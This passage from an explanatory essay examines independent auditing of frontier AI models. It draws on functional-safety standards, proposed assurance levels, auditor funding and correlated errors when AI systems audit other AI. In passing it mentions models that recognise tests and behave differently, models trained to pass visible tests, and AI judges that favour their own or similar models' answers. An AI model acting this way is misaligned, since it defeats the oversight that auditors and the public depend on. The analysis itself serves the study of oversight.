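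If the weapon case is credible at all, the minimum is an independent organisation, however familiar the design. The harm scale does not account for likelihood, so the requirement is the same whether someone puts the chance at one in a million or expects it to happen next year. Only someone who thinks the case is impossible can leave it out.

That sceptic still has to account for the plant explosion, where the minimum depends on the five factors that make the stricter level more appropriate. The developer's experience with similar models favours the lenient level only weakly because, as Manheim and colleagues note, new abilities can appear unpredictably as models grow. The other factors all favour the stricter level. The model is extremely complex, its design has few standardised features, and the technology is so new to functional safety that the 2010 edition does not permit it in a safety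 function. The minimum is therefore again an independent organisation.

A developer could justify the lower requirement of an independent department only by arguing that no single failure of its model could kill more than one person. That might be true of a small model that summarises emails, but it is hard to believe of a model that thousands of companies connect to their own equipment. When one model serves every use, the most dangerous use should determine how independent the examiner is.

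### What the result leaves open

Under IEC 61508, an independent organisation can be part of the same company, so an audit division inside the developer could qualify. An outside firm could also qualify even if the developer chose it, paid it and could replace it the following year, as under the old audit system in Gujarat.

This gap probably matters less for the vessel. If the vessel explodes, its owner loses a plant and perhaps some of its own workers, so the owner has a selfish reason to want an honest assessment. If someone uses an AI model to make a weapon, the developer might face lawsuits and new laws, but nearly all of the victims would be strangers to it.

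An in-house division also does little for people who cannot inspect the model, because they can't inspect the division either. Brundage and colleagues accept that internal audit teams can have some independence from product teams, but don't think these teams can provide credible assurance on their own.

So the premises about outsiders and the developer's interest support a stricter rule than IEC's, under which the examiner comes from outside the company and the company cannot quietly choose or drop them. The functional safety requirement is a minimum, and the case for going beyond it has to come from the evidence on financial, pollution and factory audits.

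### AI Assurance Levels

Frontier AI Auditing is the most detailed account so far of what going beyond the minimum would involve. Its contributors come from about 30 organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from the proposal. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Its cost estimates are very rough.

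| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor relies on | Who audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one system, with much of the company's account taken on trust | One organisation, which discloses conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Internal records, logs and interviews with staff | Accredited organisations with cooling-off periods, varied income and disclosed terms |
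| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several accredited auditors, whom someone other than the developer pays |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Evidence that would expose deliberate deception, such as tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

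Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible, though AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if investment began soon.

AALs are easy to confuse with SILs because of their names. An AAL grades how thorough an audit is, not how reliable the safeguards are, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

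IEC 61508 sets the examiner's independence according to the possible harm, whereas the AALs start with how sure the reader needs to be. Brundage and colleagues leave mostly open which developer needs which level. The weapon filter belongs in the most severe category on IEC's harm scale, but they recommend the second of four levels for its developer today, mainly because nobody can yet carry out audits at the two higher levels. METR's arrangement at Anthropic probably fits AAL-2 best. METR meets AAL-3's requirement not to depend on the developer's fees, but it cannot see the architecture of the models.

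Under AAL-1 and AAL-2 the developer may still pay, so Brundage and colleagues add safeguards. Everyone on an audit team should disclose financial ties to the developer, and the lead auditors should own no shares in it. People who move between a developer and an auditor should wait out a cooling-off period. The audit firm should not depend on one client for a large part of its income. Other professions often cap that share at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that served only the six signatories of the White House Accord, with equal fees, would exceed both limits, because it would get nearly 17% of its income from each.

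Standard contract terms are meant to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. If every auditor demands the same access and the same right to publish, a developer cannot get looser terms by switching auditors. It could still look for an auditor who is more likely to give the opinion it wants, as Vale reportedly did at Brumadinho. Publishing the name of every auditor who withdrew or refused would make that harder.

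Changing who pays the auditor is the safeguard with the most evidence behind it. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and an industry-wide levy as possible sources of payment. They favour studying insurers and regulators first. An insurer loses money if the auditor overlooks a fault, so it wants an accurate audit. However, a policy caps what the insurer pays, and a catastrophe could cost far more, so this incentive is weakest for the most harmful faults.

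A levy or a public fund comes closest to the Gujarat reform, and it need not cost much. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular funding model because evidence is lacking, but they want progress by the end of 2026. Anthropic acknowledged this autumn that there is still no settled way to fund this work.

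### Public or private auditors?

Governments could also do the auditing themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared how nine industries divide the work between public and private auditors, mostly in the United States. They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors, such as the harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. These are four of the nine, with their estimate for AI:

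| Industry | Average score | Who audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | Public bodies judge the evidence and share the work of collecting it |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | Public bodies take a large part in every step |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Private auditors do most of the work |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies oversee them |
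| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 | Unsettled |

Public bodies did more of the auditing where the stakes were higher and where a few companies dominated the market. Where there were many companies and products, as with radio devices, no public body could have examined them all.

The range for AI is wide because people disagree about the risks. If the risks are as high as in aviation or nuclear power, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies or their appointed specialists run the tests that need access to a model's inner workings or touch on national security. Private firms under public oversight could audit a developer's governance and security and run simpler tests. A country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this.

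The comparison shows how industries divide the work, but not how they should. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the audits were effective, and some of their measures are crude. For example, they measured public concern by counting news search results. Aviation oversight is also less public than it first appears, since Boeing's employees did part of the regulator's checking of the 737 MAX.

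Their most useful contribution is the publicly appointed auditor, a private specialist whom a public body selects. IEC 61508 has no such category, and on its scale this auditor is as independent as one whom the developer selects. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient if the developer does the hiring, and a reason to do good work if a regulator does. This suggests a change to Stein and colleagues' own plan. An audit of whether staff skipped a weapons test may not need government scientists, but a public body could still choose the auditor.

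### Nobody agrees on the criteria

An auditor needs criteria to judge the evidence against, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no detailed, generally accepted criteria exist for frontier AI. Manheim and colleagues go further and call the current rush to write standards harmful, because it produces many inconsistent documents that soon go out of date. Until early 2023, for instance, people assumed that models that only produce text could not carry out projects with many steps. Then the program AutoGPT linked several copies of a model to do so, and no earlier audit had tested for that.

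Fixed tests have other problems. If a standard sets a numerical limit for risk, companies tend to let risk rise to that limit. If the test questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model can then pass without being any safer.

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board, like the one that sets American accounting standards. It would issue guidance as new cases arise, relying mainly on principles with some minimum rules. Regulators, auditors, developers and the public would all take part, because standards that developers control could become a way of avoiding regulation. They admit that a board would not by itself prevent the industry from capturing it. Brundage and colleagues want a second kind of body to inspect auditors' work, with the power to take away their accreditation.

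Auditing does not have to wait for the board. Two of the three questions in IEC's definition of an audit need no outside standard, because the auditor can answer them by comparing the procedures with the developer's own plan and the records with the procedures. Anyone with access to the records could check today whether a developer ran its weapons test before each of its last ten releases. Brundage and colleagues give a similar finding as an example of what an AAL-2 audit could conclude.

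Whether the procedures are suitable is harder to judge, and it matters more when the developer wrote the plan. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers' safety policies often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and describe safeguards vaguely. A developer can easily comply with a vague plan, so without agreed criteria the only protection is an auditor who is competent enough to notice the problem and free to publish it.

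### SILs do not fit trained networks

Safety engineers also have doubts about the comparison. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle "black box" software, whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and that the statistical alternative is controversial. Ladkin also criticises the 2024 ISO and IEC guidance on AI in safety functions. It treats the AI as a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults, which does not describe a network that does the controlling itself, such as those NASA used to help fly damaged aircraft. Ladkin writes about control systems, not language models, but a language model is no easier to analyse.

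Khlaaf explains that the stricter methods IEC 61508 requires at higher SILs would not solve this, because developers design how a trained network learns but not what it learns. Strict methods therefore reveal much less about how the network will behave.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, from describing its surroundings to making the complete case that it is safe. The makers of a general-purpose model do not know where people will use it, so they struggle with the first five steps. The next two steps are difficult because nobody understands in detail how the model works. That leaves testing from the outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby say gives very low confidence.

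Suppose an AI system's weapon filter blocks all 500 dangerous requests in a test. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of blocking all 500 would be (1 − p)^500, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.006. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the filter fails on fewer than 6 in 1,000 requests of that kind, which is within the SIL 2 range. A SIL 4 claim would require about 30,000 requests without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for requests like those in the test, and attackers will look for different ones.

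This objection is a strong reason not to give an AI model a SIL, but it is not a reason to do without independent examiners. IEC 61508 calls for people's judgement because nobody can calculate the chance of a mistake in a specification or a program, and a trained network leaves even more to judgement. But if an independent auditor's methods are weak, even an honest verdict can't be a confident one.

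Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a simple, well-understood guard around the AI. A nuclear reactor's protection system works this way, monitoring a few measurements such as temperature and pressure without modelling the core in detail. If an AI controlled the vessel's valves, the ordinary 2.6 bar trip could still shut the inlet, and an assessor could examine the trip under the existing standard. A chatbot has no comparably simple measurement to monitor. Deciding whether an answer would help someone make a weapon usually takes another trained network, which raises the same assessment problem.

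### Too few experts, and too much access

Most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation at specialised non-profits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. If a law required thorough audits of every developer at once, the audits would probably be rushed.

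Some audit work needs no rare skill, such as comparing test dates with release dates. For the rest, a lead auditor can hire specialists, including people who recently left a developer, as long as they have a narrow task and disclose their ties. The lead could end up merely approving the conclusions of a specialist with conflicts of interest, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead sign the findings personally. Using specialists with ties to developers relaxes the independence rule where expertise is scarce, which seems better than keeping the rule and losing the expertise.

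Developers also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself. The danger is real, since a thief could run a stolen model without the developer's filters. But developers already trust their own employees with the same material, and other industries let outsiders examine secrets. When one company considers buying another, a separate team may study the confidential files without taking part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could similarly work on site, on the developer's monitored computers. Software also exists that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, though as of early 2026 its users had tried it only on small systems.

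Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may have to sign confidentiality agreements, provided the agreements are public, so that readers know what the auditors were not allowed to tell them. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them.

### Audits that lend false comfort

An audit can do harm if it makes people less careful. Khlaaf warns that safety terms can give a false sense of safety when a developer uses them without the rigour they imply. Even an accurate audit can mislead. A developer may have many versions of a model, including internal ones with fewer safeguards, and a good report may cover only the public version and not the riskiest one. The developer may also change a filter soon after the audit.

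Manheim and colleagues describe a subtler version. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses and the auditor's tests reveal 20. The developer corrects those 20, and the auditor repeats the tests and concludes in the final report that no problems remain. The other 80 are still there, and readers never learn that the first round found any. Manheim and colleagues therefore want auditors to report what they found even if the developer has since fixed it. They would also treat it as a warning sign if a developer had recorded no safety failures of its own before the audit.

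Functional safety has had this problem for decades. A certificate headed "SIL 2 capability" can also mislead a careless buyer, and the remedy is to state exactly what the certificate covers. Brundage and colleagues propose that each AI audit state its level, its assumptions and the changes that would invalidate it, and that the result be withdrawn or downgraded if such a change occurs. This would help specialists more than the public, who may remember only that the model passed.

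### Auditors with a cause

Officials in the Trump administration distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of the evaluators' ties to effective altruism. The safeguards in Frontier AI Auditing deal mostly with money and jobs, so they would detect an auditor who owned shares in a developer far more easily than one who wanted the developer to fail. Ending company fees could make this worse by leaving evaluators more dependent on philanthropy, which already provides part of their funding. Donors who pay for AI safety work usually have opinions about AI.

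Developers and officials have a fair complaint if such an auditor can choose the tests after seeing the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks in advance, as many scientists do, and keep records that would let another auditor repeat the work. An auditor who had promised in September to accept a filter that blocked 99% of dangerous requests could not demand 99.9% in November. The developer could correct factual errors and have its objections recorded. A regulator could also have a second auditor, with different sponsors, repeat a random sample of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

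Having government do the audits would replace one set of ties with another. Stein and colleagues rate public bodies as highly independent because they face public scrutiny, but officials may want a national company to beat its foreign rivals, or may dislike its chief executive. The administration that complained about the evaluators' sympathies had signed an accord with the companies those evaluators assess.

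## What if the auditor is itself an AI system?

Expert auditors are scarce, and one way to make up for this is to let AI do part of the examining. PwC and Deloitte are adopting AI agents for work such as analysing financial statements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026). The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* from the watchdog, Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), lists other current and potential uses, including matching documents to samples and summarising meetings. Researchers also use AI models to grade other models' output, because there is too much for people to read.

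Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, ask who audits an AI auditor. Suppose the vessel's owner uses an AI agent to plan and review the valve tests, and an outside firm audits that agent with its own AI agent. The firm could count as an independent organisation under IEC 61508. But if both agents run on the same model, and that model tends not to check whether a closed valve leaks, the firm's agent will probably miss the gap for the same reason the owner's agent did.

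### The beta factor

Safety engineers have long had this problem with duplicate hardware. Suppose the vessel's pressure transmitter fails on 1 demand in 100, and the company fits a second one, so that either can trigger the trip. If the two failed for unrelated reasons, both would fail on roughly 1 demand in 10,000. But a clogged pipe connection serving both, or a technician miscalibrating both, would disable them together.

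The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause like this. With a beta of 5%, common causes alone would disable both transmitters on 1 demand in 2,000. The pair would be about 17 times more reliable than one transmitter, instead of the 100 times it would be if their failures were independent. Adding more transmitters of the same type would not reduce that 1 in 2,000 if the common cause disables them all.

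Annex D of IEC 61508-6 explains how to estimate beta. Engineers score the design of the sensors, valves and logic against a set of tables, and the score determines beta. The annex is guidance rather than a requirement, and it covers only hardware, so it would not help anyone estimate how often two people make the same mistake about a pressure limit. IEC's 2025 draft of the next edition adds methods for duplicate parts on one circuit board and for complex chips, but still covers only hardware.

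Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor to an auditor and the system it audits, instead of to two transmitters. Beta is then the share of the auditor's misses that come from something the two have in common, such as a model, tools or safety filters. This extends the method from broken parts to errors of judgement, which the IEC does not do.

### Grading the auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three separate questions.

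| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does it share with the audited system? | Who could have altered the evidence undetected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The system, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the same version of the model | The company that controls the logs |
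| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud service; the model and tools come from elsewhere | The provider, but only by inventing a record before signing it |
| 3 | An outside party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Only someone who had compromised the secure hardware that makes the records |

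The levels of independence in IEC 61508 deal only with the first question, and they do not match this scale exactly. An in-house safety division with its own director and budget counts as an independent organisation under IEC 61508 but falls between grades 1 and 2 on this scale. On the other hand, this scale separates Gujarat's old auditors (grade 2) from the new ones (grade 3).

For the second question, grade 3 also requires fixed-rule checks, which are ordinary programs that always give the same output for the same input. A short program that compared the pressure limit in the vessel's specification with the one in the hazard analysis would detect that 6.2 and 2.6 differ, without relying on a model that anyone else uses. But it would miss the error if the hazard analysis contained the same wrong limit.

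The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that anyone who wants an undeserved pass needs to succeed on only one question, so a high grade on one cannot make up for a low grade on another. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor uses the audited company's model and relies on the audited system's account of itself, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, and the overall grade is 0. If a company will not disclose which components its system uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.

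The weakest-link rule treats a 1 for control and a 1 for evidence alike, though one may be worse than the other. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and want auditors to publish all three grades, using the lowest only as a summary.

The grades also don't measure whether the evidence is complete. One company that applied them to its own records had to exclude 82 web addresses because its tool might have read only part of the page. A signature on such a record proves that nobody changed it, but not that it covers the whole page. Tests of behaviour are also weakened because a model may recognise a test and act differently from usual.

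### An internal audit that scores zero

Ghanem and Al-Bander's main example is an AI agent that matches a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags any mismatches. The company's internal audit team sets up a second agent to repeat the matching. The second agent uses the same family of models and the same connections to the company's data, and it reads logs that the provider controls.

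The audit team gets a 1 for control because it is separate from the purchasing agent's operators but has the same reporting line. The audit gets a 0 for shared components and a 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0, the same as if the agent had certified itself.

They then estimate what such an audit would find. Suppose the purchasing agent misses 100 of 1,000 possible faults. They assume a beta of 0.90, so the second agent misses 90 of those 100 for the same reason. It catches nearly all of the other 10. They also assume that an internal team reports only 60% of what it learns, so about 6 of the 100 missed faults (5.9%) are reported.

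That figure applies to faults that leave a trace in ordinary logs, such as a duplicate invoice with different payment details. If an operator had rewritten the log, the audit would find nothing, however good the second agent was.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the 0.90 and the 60% rather than measuring them. When they vary both within a range they consider plausible, the result runs from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors find by their own checks, so it estimates what the second agent adds, not what a whole audit department would achieve.

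Two other cases suggest that the choice of model can matter more than who employs the auditor. An outside firm that uses the audited agent's model family would expose 8.9% of the faults it finds hardest to catch, even with tamper-evident records. An internal team with unrelated models, fixed-rule checks and the best records would expose 51.6%.

This comparison depends heavily on how honest each auditor is. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an outside firm reports 90% of what it finds even though the audited company hires and pays it. In Gujarat, auditors hired and paid this way reported only about 35% of excessive pollution readings. They probably never took some of the missing readings, but 90% still looks high. At 35%, an outside firm with the best technology would detect and report about 30% of the hardest faults, not the 77% that Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate. Who appoints the auditor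 may therefore matter much more than their results imply.

### Ten auditors, two opinions

A company that adds more auditors to make up for a weak one gains less if they tend to miss the same problems, just as a pollster learns less from ten people in one household than from ten strangers. If the misses of any two auditors have a correlation of ρ, then n auditors are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) unrelated ones.

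At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent auditors. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and however many there are, they are never equivalent to more than 2.

Adding more agents from the same model family also wouldn't catch the faults that the whole family misses, which number 90 in the purchasing example. A single auditor that also missed 10% of faults, but whose misses were unrelated to the purchasing agent's, would let only 10 through. For models from different makers, Ghanem and Al-Bander put beta at about 0.46, which raises the minimum number of escaped faults to 46 in 1,000. They compare that beta with the 0.5% to 5% that IEC 61508 expects for diverse programmable electronics.

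The floor could be much lower than that. Taiko Toeda, who repeated the calculations, pointed out that a correlation between pairs of auditors cannot show whether every auditor would miss certain faults or those faults are just hard to find. If they are just hard to find, nine reviewers with the same correlation would miss about 9 faults in 1,000 instead of 46, and adding reviewers would keep reducing that number. Ghanem and Al-Bander now describe their floors as upper limits. To settle the question, somebody would have to plant known faults and test panels of at least three auditors.

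### How alike are the mistakes of AI models?

The 0.46 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested models on a language task, not on audits. Nine models from seven makers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. On 1,000 such items, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

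On one of Kohli's tasks, using models from different makers lowered the correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for same-maker pairs to about 0.39. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different makers. Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumptions imply a much larger drop, from about 0.68 to 0.43. The drop was larger on another of Kohli's tasks, at about 0.11, but still less than half the drop those assumptions imply.

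*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger sample of 71 models, tested on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. A company that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

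AI models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

A model is a lenient judge of another model that makes similar mistakes, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large model from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of the answers from a model in the rival Llama family. But on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

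Models are also lenient towards their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the names of the models that wrote them hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. Answer quality can't explain the difference, because the rankings compared are of the same answers. Showing the names reduced the bias slightly, so it does not depend on recognising a name.

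AI judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are strict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested objective criteria that a program can check. When an answer had failed a criterion, a model could be more than 50% more likely to mark it as passing by mistake if the answer was its own. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

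None of these researchers studied audits. An auditing agent can read records and run programs, so it has more evidence than a model that judges a short answer from memory. But a company that uses one model both to do a task and to check the work should expect the check to be too favourable.

People share blind spots too, as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of question, about twice the estimate for the nine models. The figure for people may be too high, because the right answer is defined as whatever most people chose, so a mistake that most people made would count as correct.

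### What Britain's audit regulator advises

In March 2026, the FRC published guidance for firms that use AI in audits of company accounts. Its press release, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator and states that "the human auditor is always accountable". Under a similar rule from Ghanem and Al-Bander, AI may gather evidence, but a named person must sign the opinion and be able to withhold it.

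The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers the risks that the AI's output is faulty, that auditors misuse good output, and that the firm's method fails to meet auditing standards. To reduce the risk of faulty output, it suggests having one model review another's work. It adds that a model can even meaningfully review its own output if the firm instructs it to look for different things.

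On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, a model that reviews itself gets a 0 for shared components. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates slips from built-in errors, much as safety engineers separate random failures from systematic ones. A model may well notice on a second reading that it skipped a clause in a contract, but if it misunderstood the clause, it will probably misunderstand it again. The FRC says that using different models reduces the risk further, but Kohli's results suggest that this helps less than one might expect.

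The FRC relies on several safeguards, including testing the tool beforehand, training staff and having people review the results. It warns reviewers about automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces. Its two worked examples differ a lot in how much the reviewer has to check.

In one case, an AI tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings. The auditor still has to read the minutes, so they have a fair chance of noticing what the summary left out. In the other, a tool scores contracts for risk, and the auditor tests the ones with high scores. Nobody has to check each score, and the firm relies mainly on how well the tool did in earlier tests. If the tool wrongly gives a contract a low score, an auditor might never look at it.
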